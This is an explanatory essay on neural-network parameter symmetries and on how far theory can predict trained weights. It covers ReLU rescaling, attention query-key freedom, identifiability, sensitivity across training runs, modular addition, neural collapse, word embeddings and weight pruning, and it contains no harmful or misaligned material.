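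The unit's behaviour does determine two facts about its three parameters. The unit switches on at x = 0.5, which is minus the bias divided by the input weight, and from there its contribution rises with a slope of 6, the product of the input and output weights. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, apply the same count to whole networks and find one redundant parameter for each hidden unit. By this count, the fraud detector's 497 parameters amount to 481 independent parameters.

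Some networks replace the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and their units don't have this freedom. The only other way to write 3 tanh(2x − 1) with a single tanh unit is −3 tanh(−2x + 1), so the bias has to be −1 or 1.

### Queries, keys and rotations

An attention head's weights can change in many more ways than a ReLU unit's without affecting its output. The head multiplies each token's activations by a query matrix and a key matrix to get two lists of numbers, the query and the key. To score an earlier token, it multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. A query of (1, 1) and a key of (1, 1) give a score of 2. If the matrices change so that the first number in every query is 10 times as large and the first number in every key is a tenth as large, the query becomes (10, 1), the key becomes (0.1,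 1), and the score is still 2.

The query matrix can also mix the numbers in a query in any way that the key matrix can undo. For a head with queries of length 64, as in GPT-2 Small, this gives 64² = 4,096 independent ways to change the weights without changing any score. The matrices that determine what information the head passes on can be changed in the same number of ways without affecting the result. Over the model's 144 heads, this comes to about 1.2 million independent changes. That is only 1 per cent of the number of parameters, but such changes can alter practically all of the 28 million weights in the attention matrices.

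Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which treats a query or key as a series of pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Suppose the distance between two tokens turns the key by 90 degrees relative to the query. The original key, (1, 1), becomes (−1, 1), and its score with the original query is 0. The altered key, (0.1, 1), becomes (−1, 0.1), and its score with the altered query is −9.9, so the change no longer cancels out.

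Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that each pair can still be rotated and scaled as a whole. This takes two numbers per pair, so a head with queries of length 64 has 64 free dimensions between its queries and keys instead of 4,096. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same result and adds that more freedom remains if several pairs rotate at the same speed. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) explains that sharing keys between heads reduces the freedom further. Its formula gives 1,024 free dimensions per layer for Llama-2-70B, which uses both techniques, compared with about a million for a similar layer that uses neither. Neither technique removes all the freedom in the other two matrices.

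### A bias with no effect

Kozyra and Bronstein mention in passing that the bias added to an attention head's keys can take any value at all. A head converts its scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 1 and 2 give shares of 0.27 and 0.73, and so do scores of 6 and 7, because only the difference matters. For any one query, a bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the shares. (With rotary encoding it does have an effect, since the model rotates the bias by a different angle at each position.)

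The bias's value is easy to explain without referring to the data, because the bias doesn't affect the loss. Its gradient is therefore always zero, and plain gradient descent leaves it at its starting value, apart from rounding errors. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step and would gradually take the bias to zero.

### What the outputs determine

Apart from such cases, a network's outputs can reveal a lot about its parameters. A ReLU unit leaves a crease in the output where it switches on, like the one at x = 0.5 in the earlier example. Someone who can only query a network can sometimes work out its weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling, by finding the creases and measuring how the slope changes across them. Deng and colleagues describe a series of papers on recovering parameters this way.

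Identifiability theorems give the conditions under which this is possible in principle. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, reordering and rescaling units are the only changes that leave the network's function the same, unless two units switch on at exactly the same place. If two units both switch on at 0.5 and contribute slopes of 4 and 2, only the total of 6 can be recovered from the function. Units that never switch on are another exception. With an input weight of zero, a bias of 0 and a bias of −1 both give an output of zero for every input, and no rescaling turns one into the other.

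The results for deeper ReLU networks are weaker. If the layers never get wider from input to output, or if they are all wider than the input, then for a substantial set of parameter settings, only reordering and rescaling neurons leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Other settings may allow more changes. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, such extra freedom was less common in wide networks and more common in deep ones. Deng and colleagues prove that, apart from reordering and rescaling, no sufficiently regular rule can change the parameters of every ReLU network of a given shape without changing any of their outputs. Their proof does not rule out additional changes that work only for particular networks.

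For a single attention layer, Tran and colleagues prove that the outputs determine even the number of heads, if the heads all differ and none of their matrices is degenerate. Almost all parameter settings meet these conditions. But trained parameters aren't picked at random, so a trained model could still contain a layer that doesn't meet them.

These theorems also assume that we know the output for every possible input, whereas a network is trained only on particular examples. If two pixels are always equally bright in the training images, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on those pixels have the same effect on those images as 0.2 and 0.2. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found six different solutions even for XOR when they trained networks with two hidden ReLU units from random starting weights.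 The solutions fell into two families that solved the task by computing different functions.

### How training chooses among equivalent settings

Although many settings give the same output, training doesn't treat them all alike. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared parameters, which changes a lot when we rescale a unit:

| Scaling factor | Input weight | Bias | Output weight | Sum of squares |
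|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.3 | 500.09 |
| 1.16 | 2.32 | −1.16 | 2.59 | 13.42 |

The last row has the smallest possible sum, which occurs when the squares of the input weight and bias add up to the square of the output weight. For a unit with this function, weight decay therefore favours a bias of −1.16. Engineers often exempt biases from weight decay, in which case it favours −1.22. So a choice in the training code can partly explain a bias.

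Without weight decay, the starting values leave a trace. Call the input weight w, the bias b and the output weight a. Rescaling the unit doesn't change the loss, which means that

w ∂L/∂w + b ∂L/∂b = a ∂L/∂a

When gradient descent takes very small steps, a unit that computes a × max(0, wx + b) keeps the same value of w² + b² − a² throughout training. Suppose the trained unit computes 3 × max(0, 2x − 1). Its bias b is −1.16 if this quantity started at 0, and −1.20 if it started at 1. The unit's function and the starting value of w² + b² − a² therefore determine the bias exactly.

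Larger steps break this rule and also prevent gradient descent from settling at minima that are too sharp. Deng and colleagues note that rescaling can make the loss surface around a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's function. If the only training example is x = 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness is 19 for the original unit and about 100 for the version scaled by 10. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/0.05 = 40, so it could stay at the original weights but not at the scaled ones.

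Other optimisers tend toward different solutions. Adam, which is popular for training language models, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so the quantity above doesn't stay constant. Researchers have also designed optimisers whose steps don't depend on the scale of the units.

Even with these constraints, training doesn't fully determine the individual weights. Weight decay fixes how an attention head divides its strength between queries and keys, but not how the two are rotated together, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squares. Without rotary encoding, this leaves 2,016 of the 4,096 dimensions of freedom for queries of length 64. Reordering the units in an ordinary hidden layer also makes no difference to weight decay or the learning rule, so which unit learns which function depends on the random starting weights.

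### The butterfly effect

So far the network's function has been held fixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether training reliably arrives at the same function. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At a chosen point in training, they copied the network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both copies on the same examples in the same order. They also removed every other source of randomness, so any later difference came from that change.

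Some of the changes imitated one extra training step, and others were random noise. At the very start of training, a change of 0.01 per cent of the typical size of the starting weights was enough to lead the copies to clearly different solutions, and so was a change to a single weight. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10 per cent of the typical starting size made a difference.

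To decide whether two solutions were really different, Kwok and colleagues measured the **loss barrier** between them. They moved in a straight line from one set of parameters to the other and recorded how far the loss rose above what one would expect from the two ends:

barrier = max over t of [ L(tA + (1 − t)B) − tL(A) − (1 − t)L(B) ]

Here A and B are the two sets of parameters, and t runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and averaging their parameters gives another good network.

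A high barrier can lie between two networks that compute the same function, as the XOR network shows. Swapping its two hidden units gives an equivalent copy. If we average the copy's parameters with the original's, both hidden units become max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), and both output weights become −0.5. The averaged network outputs −0.5 instead of 1 when exactly one input is 1, even though the original and the copy both compute XOR perfectly. The barrier disappears if we put the copy's units back in their original order before averaging.

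Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. This didn't lower the barriers at all, although in earlier studies the same algorithm had lowered them somewhat between networks with unrelated starting weights. Kwok and colleagues concluded that the copies had learned different functions and were not just the same network with its units reordered, but they couldn't rule out that a better algorithm would find a match.

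They also compared the activations near the end of each network using Angular CKA, which ranges from 0 degrees for perfectly similar activations to 90 degrees for completely dissimilar ones. Earlier and larger changes led to larger angles. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Theiss and colleagues show that two networks with exactly the same function can have almost unrelated activations, for instance when a layer contains extra units whose output weights are zero.

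A test of combined predictions is more convincing. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original and the changed ResNet-20, accuracy improved more for pairs with less similar activations. Averaging two identical functions would gain nothing, so these networks must have made different mistakes. The pattern didn't hold for a different image model that they fine-tuned on a related dataset.

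Wider and shallower networks were more stable, and so were networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training, but combining the two didn't remove the sensitivity. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable, but more training beforehand didn't always help. On two language tasks, the final version of the language model BERT was more sensitive than versions from earlier in its training.

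### What recurs across runs

The changed copies of ResNet-20 still classified photographs about equally well, and other research has found more similarities between separate training runs. According to a conjecture published in 2022, independently trained networks lie in the same low-loss region once their units are put in a matching order. Researchers then matched the units of some image classifiers and merged the networks with little loss of accuracy.

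Transformers are harder to match because their attention heads have the additional freedom in queries and keys. Tran and colleagues first pair the heads of two models by comparing the product of the query and key matrices, which stays the same however the head's strength is divided between them, and a similar product of the other two matrices. They then look for the rotation and scaling that bring each pair of heads closest together. In tests on six-layer models that differed only in the first attention layer, pairing the heads alone left an average of 62 to 91 per cent of the loss barrier, while the full method left 7 to 12 per cent. Much of the apparent difference between the trained heads therefore came from different ways of writing the same computation.

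When every layer started from new random weights, the method worked only on small datasets. It failed on ImageNet and on all three large text collections tested. So nobody can yet show that two independently trained language models have the same weights up to symmetry. The method could have missed something the large models had in common, since nobody has a complete list of a transformer's symmetries or a guaranteed way to find the best match.

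Few individual units recur when a model is trained again from a different seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that 1 to 5 per cent of units had counterparts in the other models that responded to the same text. This figure probably understates how much the models had in common, because networks that represent features in superposition could share many features without sharing units.

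Whole patterns of activations may recur more widely, as in the growing resemblance between language and vision models. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that models converge on a common way of representing the world as they improve. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence was an artifact of how researchers had measured similarity. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best-matching pair scores higher by chance.

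To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and kept only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. Using 204 pairs of vision and language models, they then checked how closely similarity tracked the ability of the language model:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
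| Linear CKA (overall pattern) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure finds the 10 items that each model places closest to a given item and counts how many are on both lists. With 1,024 items, chance would produce an overlap of about 1 per cent. As models improved, their lists of neighbours overlapped more, but their distances between items did not become more similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern from a different test, in which the agreement weakened as the researchers required the models' similarity values to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that counting shared neighbours places no constraint on the distances.

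Two models could both place "crow" near "raven" using completely different activations. But the study compared vision models with language models, and two training runs of the same architecture might produce models with more in common.

### Giving units an identity

If only chance determines which unit performs which function, engineers can try to design networks in which something else determines it. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study networks in which each weight has a fixed part, identical in every run, and may also have a trained part.

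A layer with one input and two units might need a weight of 2 on one unit and −2 on the other. In an ordinary network, either unit could take either weight. But the two assignments differ if the first unit's weight has a fixed part of 1 and the second's has a fixed part of −1. Giving the first unit the weight of 2 requires adjustable parts of 1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. The opposite assignment requires −3 and 3, whose squares add up to 18. Both assignments are possible, but weight decay favours the first, so each unit should end up with the same weight in most runs.

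When this works, engineers can merge two runs without first matching their units. It doesn't always work, because the data may obscure the difference between the units. For example, cutting a unit off from one pixel does little to set it apart if neighbouring pixels contain almost the same information. Bürgin and colleagues argue that this is why some earlier attempts to break the symmetry had little effect.

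In a network where each unit has its own identity, the reason unit 7 detects a particular feature doesn't depend on the random seed. The exact value of a weight still depends on the function learned in that run, and different runs may learn different functions.

### What a theory could still predict

In their description of training, Simon and colleagues specify the starting weights only as random numbers with a chosen spread. A theory based on that description therefore makes the same predictions for two runs that differ only in their random draw. It can predict quantities that symmetry leaves unchanged and that come out much the same for every seed, such as the test loss, and quantities that symmetry doesn't determine but training does, such as the sharpness near 2/η. For other quantities, it can predict only the probability of each result. In theory, the calculation could include the actual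 starting weights, but for ResNet-20 it would need every weight to extremely high precision and might be no shorter than rerunning the training. In some simplified networks, however, theorists can predict the learned weights up to symmetry.

The symmetries also support the view that a single parameter is the wrong thing to explain. A ReLU unit's bias of −1 can describe the same behaviour as a bias of −10, depending on the scale of the unit's weights. But the quantities that do have a definite value, such as the point where the unit switches on, still describe individual units, so someone could accept the symmetry argument and keep explaining networks one unit at a time.

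Researchers who divide networks into parts must make sure the parts don't depend on an arbitrary choice. Goodfire's subcomponents partly meet this requirement. If we change the basis of a head's queries and keys, a subcomponent of the query matrix still responds to the same text but adds different numbers to the query. A harder problem is that a part found in one training run may have no counterpart in the next. A single network can also be divided in several ways.

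Even if the trained values are mainly a record of the data, they also reflect much that didn't come from it, such as the order of the units and the rotation of the attention heads. Lillicrap and Kording's advice to explain the recipe instead of the trained values still makes sense for what most runs have in common. It is less useful for explaining a particular mistake, because changing one starting weight, with the same photographs and training code, produced a ResNet-20 that made different mistakes.

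## Where theory has predicted learned weights

Trained weights are easiest to calculate for a deep linear network, which is an ordinary network without ReLUs or biases. Its layers are together equivalent to a single layer, but training is still complicated because the output depends on the product of the layers' weights, so the best change to one layer depends on the weights in the others.

### Deep linear networks

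Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out how a linear network with one hidden layer changes during training. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which engineers can arrange by preprocessing the data. Training then depends on the data only through one matrix, which records how strongly each input correlates with each output.

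Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and the matrix tells the network to compute

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Adding these equations gives y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂. So the task splits into two separate parts, or modes, one for the sum of the inputs, with strength 3, and one for their difference, with strength 1. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into modes in a similar way.

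Saxe and colleagues also assumed starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with each other. Each mode then has only two numbers to learn, a strength u on the way into the hidden layer and a strength v on the way out. If the target strength is s, the error is proportional to (s − uv)², and gradient descent with very small steps becomes

τ du/dt = v(s − uv)
τ dv/dt = u(s − uv)

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and t counts passes through the data. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and their product a = uv obeys

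τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A small a grows roughly exponentially, then slows down and levels off at s. From a starting value a₀, the exact solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A mode reaches half its final strength when e^(2st/τ) equals s/a₀ − 1. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, this happens at t = 1.33 for the mode with s = 3 and at t = 3.45 for the mode with s = 1.

| Time | Strength of sum mode | Strength of difference mode | Effect of x₁ on y₁ | Effect of x₂ on y₁ |
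|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.87 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The network learns the sum of its inputs well before it learns their difference. With a single hidden unit, it would learn only the sum.

The formula also worked without the assumption about the starting weights. Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random starting weights on an artificial dataset of 32 items with 1,000 features each. The modes followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay because they competed with each other. A network with tanh units behaved similarly, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

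But the formula for a(t) doesn't determine the individual weights. These are the first-layer weights of two networks that have both finished learning the example:

| Weight | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to first hidden unit | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| x₂ to first hidden unit | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| x₁ to second hidden unit | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| x₂ to second hidden unit | −0.71 | 0 |

The hidden layer of B is the hidden layer of A turned through 30 degrees, and the outgoing weights undo the turn. Outgoing weights can undo a turn through any other angle too, so the weight from x₁ to the first hidden unit could be anything between −1.41 and 1.41. The starting weights set the angle, and under Saxe and colleagues' assumptions it never changes during training. Under the theory, the squares of the two weights from x₁ sum to 2 whatever the angle. Someone who also knew the angle could calculate every weight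 at every moment of training.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a harder case because the network has to be nonlinear to do it. Numbers wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock, so with p = 7, 3 + 6 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for p = 113. It soon got all of those right, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quickly became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

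Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered the weights and found that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, it places the number n at the angle 2πkn/p. To score a possible answer c to the sum a + b, it adds up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for a few values of k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but using several makes the correct answer stand out. With p = 7 and only k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. With k = 1, 2 and 3 together, the correct answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

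Five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers removed everything else from the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so most of what they removed was noise. They then repeated the training with four other seeds and found the same algorithm each time, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
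| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The task gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. Multiplying every number in a correct sum by 3 gives another correct sum and turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency 3k. Because 113 is prime, a multiplication like this can turn any of the frequencies into any other. The choice must therefore come from something random, such as the starting weights or the selection of training sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves that emerge in a two-layer network to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which waves that happen to start with an advantage come to dominate.

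### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a formula for every weight in a network that does modular addition. The network has one hidden layer and no biases, and its units square their totals instead of applying a ReLU. A unit with frequency k has three sets of weights:

- on the first number, n: cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
- on the second number, m: cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
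- to each possible answer, q: cos(2πkq/p + φ₃)

The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways. When the unit squares the sum of its first two cosines, one of the results is a wave that depends on n + m, because 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying this wave by the third cosine gives a term

½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

as long as φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. At the correct answer, this term is ½ for every unit, so N units contribute N/2. The other terms have random phases and mostly cancel, so they grow only like √N.

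Gromov trained networks of this kind to see whether training would find the same solution. The learned weights were waves like those in the formula, with some noise, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was usually close to zero. The trained networks needed fewer units than the formula to reach perfect accuracy, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random phases do. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found qualitatively similar agreement for sums of four numbers.

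### Why training prefers waves

Other weights can also solve modular addition. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn waves, and proved that waves give the largest possible margin. The margin is the smallest gap, over all sums, between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of any wrong answer, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that as the training penalty on large weights becomes very weak, the networks with the lowest total of cross-entropy loss and penalty approach the largest margin.

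The proof breaks each unit's weights into waves of different frequencies. Each unit's contribution to the average gap is a sum over these frequencies. Each term in the sum is the product of three amplitudes, one from each of the unit's three sets of weights. If a unit splits its strength equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 0.71 of what it would be with one frequency, and the product of three amplitudes falls to 0.35. The two products add up to only 0.71, so a unit contributes about 41 per cent more to the gap by putting all its strength into one frequency.

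Any network with the largest margin therefore has a single frequency in each unit, with phases that satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. It also uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 at least once. For p = 71, each unit has 213 weights, and these rules reduce them to four numbers: a size, a frequency and two phases.

Suppose a unit has size 0.5, frequency 5 and φ₁ = 53.1 degrees. Its weight on the number 0 is 0.5 cos(53.1°), or 0.3. The number 1 is 5/71 of a full turn further around the circle, about 25.4 degrees, so its weight is 0.5 cos(78.5°), or 0.1. This explains why one weight is 0.3 and the next is 0.1, but the frequency and phases came from the random start.

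The proof assumes a network like Gromov's with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, trained on every possible sum. It also requires a penalty based on the cube of each unit's overall size instead of the usual sum of squared weights. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with this penalty, the margin approached the predicted value and almost every unit had a single frequency. With ReLU units and the usual penalty, about 90 per cent of a typical unit's power was in its main frequency.

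The theorem is less accurate for other networks. Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to five of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas the theorem would require all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same contrast between transformers and simpler networks, and adds that different hyperparameters can lead to different circuits. The theorem also can't explain why Gromov got waves with plain gradient descent, because he used squared error instead of cross-entropy and applied no penalty. His result suggests that training favours waves in more settings than the proof covers.

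Morwani and colleagues used the same approach on a task called sparse parity, in which each input is 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of a fixed subset of the inputs, such as 4 out of 10. They proved that, at the largest margin, every unit in use gives the six irrelevant inputs zero weight and the four relevant inputs weights of equal size. The networks they trained showed the same pattern.

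### The order of learning

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), by Kunin, who also co-wrote the paper on learning mechanics, and others, studies the path training takes, whereas margins describe only where it should end. They represented the number n by a fixed pattern of p values, shifted by n places. In one experiment, p was 20 and the pattern combined waves of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned these frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest, much as a deep linear network learns its modes.

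In this experiment, the pattern makes some frequencies stronger than others, so theorists can predict which one the network will learn first. When each number has its own input, as in Nanda and colleagues' work, all frequencies are equally strong, and the random initial weights determine which one the network learns first.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026), by Marchetti and colleagues, extends this analysis to longer sequences and to any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Each group has its own equivalent of frequencies, called irreducible representations, and the paper describes how they emerge during training from very small starting weights. According to the paper, work in 2025 unified two earlier accounts of what networks learn on such tasks, one based on representations and the other on subgroups.

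Theorists are less able to predict when grokking will happen. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for rotating numbers grew gradually, long before accuracy on new sums jumped. They could track its growth but had no general way to predict when accuracy would jump.

### Neural collapse

Theory also makes a prediction about the last layer of realistic image classifiers. This layer has a list of weights for each class, and the network chooses the class whose list best matches the final hidden activations. Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, which was discovered in 2020. By the end of training, the activations for all examples of a class tend to bunch tightly around their average. The class averages spread out evenly into a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. Later theoretical work showed that this arrangement minimises the cross-entropy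 loss with a little weight decay.

The weights then have to form the same shape. Suppose that all K classes are equally common, the activations have fully collapsed, and the network gives each wrong class the same small probability q. Training comes to rest where the pull of the loss on the weights balances weight decay of strength λ, and this gives

λwₖ = q(μₖ − μ̄)

Here wₖ is the weight vector for class k, μₖ is the average activation for that class, and μ̄ is the average over all classes. Each weight vector therefore points from the centre of the simplex towards one of its corners.

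Since the K lists are evenly spread and equally long, they add up to zero. If each has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between any two is c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives

c = −1/(K − 1)

For K = 4 classes, the cosine is −1/3 and the angle is 109.5 degrees. For K = 1,000, the cosine is about −0.001, so any two lists are almost perpendicular.

The simplex can point in any direction, so the theory leaves most of the detail in the weights undetermined. With four classes and 512 hidden units, the last layer has 2,048 weights. The theory makes the four classes' weight vectors equal in length and fixes the six angles between them, which puts only nine conditions on those weights. These conditions depend on the number of classes but not on what is in the pictures, so in a fully collapsed network the weights for "cat" are no closer to those for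 "dog" than to those for "lorry".

Language models don't meet the conditions for this. A simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions, but language models usually have many more tokens in their vocabulary than units in their last layer. Different tokens can also follow the same text, so the text's activations can't belong to a single next token.

### Word embeddings

The best predictions that depend on the content of real data are about word embeddings. An embedding is a list of parameters that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec adjust these lists until words that occur near each other in text have lists that match well.

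In a simplified version of word-embedding training, training pushes the dot product of two words' embeddings, wᵢ · wⱼ, toward a number Mᵢⱼ, which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. This is almost the same problem as training a deep linear network. The best embeddings consist of the strongest modes of the matrix M, and a network that starts with small weights learns these modes one at a time.

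Dhruva Karkada and his collaborators solved a model of this kind in 2025. With their solution, the embeddings can be calculated from the co-occurrence statistics without training. When trained on Wikipedia text, the simplified model learned in much the same way as word2vec, and its final embeddings did about as well on tests.

The names of the months show how the statistics can shape the embeddings. Suppose how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and neighbouring months appear together most. Apart from what all the months share, the strongest modes of M are then a cosine wave and a sine wave that repeat every 12 months. In two-dimensional embeddings, January is at (r, 0), April at (0, r) and July at (−r, 0), so the months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada and others used this kind of argument in 2026 to explain shapes in learned embeddings.

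The embeddings of the months form waves for much the same reason that the weights for modular addition do, since shifting every month forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged. But rotating the whole circle doesn't change the inner products between embeddings, so the first number in January's embedding could be anything between −r and r, where r is the circle's radius.

### The neural feature ansatz

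Another prediction applies to the first layer of many ordinary nonlinear networks. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer, and the neural feature ansatz is the guess that

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights and f is the network's output. The gradient ∇f measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The matrix on the left records how large the weights from each input are, and how closely the weights from any two inputs match. If one pixel always affects the output three times as much as another, its weights should be three times as large.

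Simon and colleagues call this rule "heuristic and inexact", but they say that it often predicts the main directions of W₁ᵀW₁ very accurately. The two-input linear network shows how it can get the directions right and the strengths wrong. Multiplying out the weights of network A gives W₁ᵀW₁, while the average on the right comes from the function that the network computes:

| Entry | W₁ᵀW₁ | (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ, added over both outputs |
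|---|---|---|
| x₁ with itself | 2 | 5 |
| x₂ with itself | 2 | 5 |
| x₁ with x₂ | 1 | 4 |

Both matrices have the sum and the difference as their modes, but the sum is three times as strong as the difference in W₁ᵀW₁ and nine times as strong in the other matrix.

Even when the ansatz is accurate, nobody can use it to calculate weights before training, because ∇f has to come from the trained network. Theorists have only partly explained why the ansatz holds. It also doesn't determine the individual weights, since networks A and B have the same W₁ᵀW₁. In a ReLU network, two sets of first-layer weights with the same product can even produce different functions.

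### How far prediction reaches

Except for neural collapse and the ansatz, these predictions start from a simple description of the data, such as two modes, a rule of arithmetic or a table of co-occurrences. Most data have no such description. Gromov points out that of the p^(p²) ways to fill a p × p table with answers from 0 to p − 1, the overwhelming majority are essentially random, so a network could only memorise them.

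This fits Lillicrap and Kording's claim that a model can't be much simpler than the knowledge its task requires. But where a simple rule does exist, it can explain thousands of weights, so a large number of weights doesn't by itself rule out a short explanation.

Networks don't always learn a rule just because it is short. In Gromov's experiments, networks trained on n³ + nm² + m never got more than 1 per cent of new examples right, even when they had seen 90 per cent of the table. He didn't know how to predict which functions a given architecture would learn. So theorists need data with a simple structure that the network can exploit.

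Word embeddings are the most realistic case in which theorists have calculated trained parameters from real data. The embeddings are trained on a full-sized collection of text, but the model has almost no other parts. It ignores word order and gives "bank" the same embedding whether the sentence is about money or a river. The networks in the 2026 papers on modular addition and groups have only two layers, and Simon and colleagues say that each of the solvable nonlinear models captures only part of how networks learn. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows*, researchers have seen waves like those in modular addition inside large language models that do arithmetic. That suggests the small networks are a useful guide to what to look for in large ones, but none of these results gives the final weights of a working language model.

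## How much a single number matters

If someone predicted every weight in a language model to three decimal places, most of those digits would make little difference to the model's performance. Engineers can round the weights heavily, or set many of them to zero, and the model still works. But in some models, setting one particular weight to zero leaves the model unable to write a sentence.

### The cost of deleting a weight

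Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, showed how to estimate the damage from deleting a weight without actually deleting it. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the slope of the loss for that weight and h is its curvature (the second derivative). Once training has converged, g is zero. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, so the cost is about

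ΔL ≈ ½hw²

Deleting a weight of 0.3 with a curvature of 0.02 would raise the loss by 0.0009. Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 would raise it by 0.01, about eleven times as much, even though the weight is smaller.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. The predicted loss matched the actual loss until they had deleted about 30 per cent of the parameters. If they retrained the network afterwards, they could delete about 60 per cent and keep almost the same performance. When they deleted parameters at random instead, the network did so badly that they couldn't show the results on the same graph.

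The formula fails for large deletions partly because it treats each weight separately. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and both weights are 0.5. The formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.125 for each weight deleted, or 0.25 for both, but deleting both actually raises it by 0.5. Deleting only one doesn't raise the loss at all if the other can increase to 1. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) therefore used the second derivatives for every pair of weights, and found that simpler methods often removed the wrong ones.

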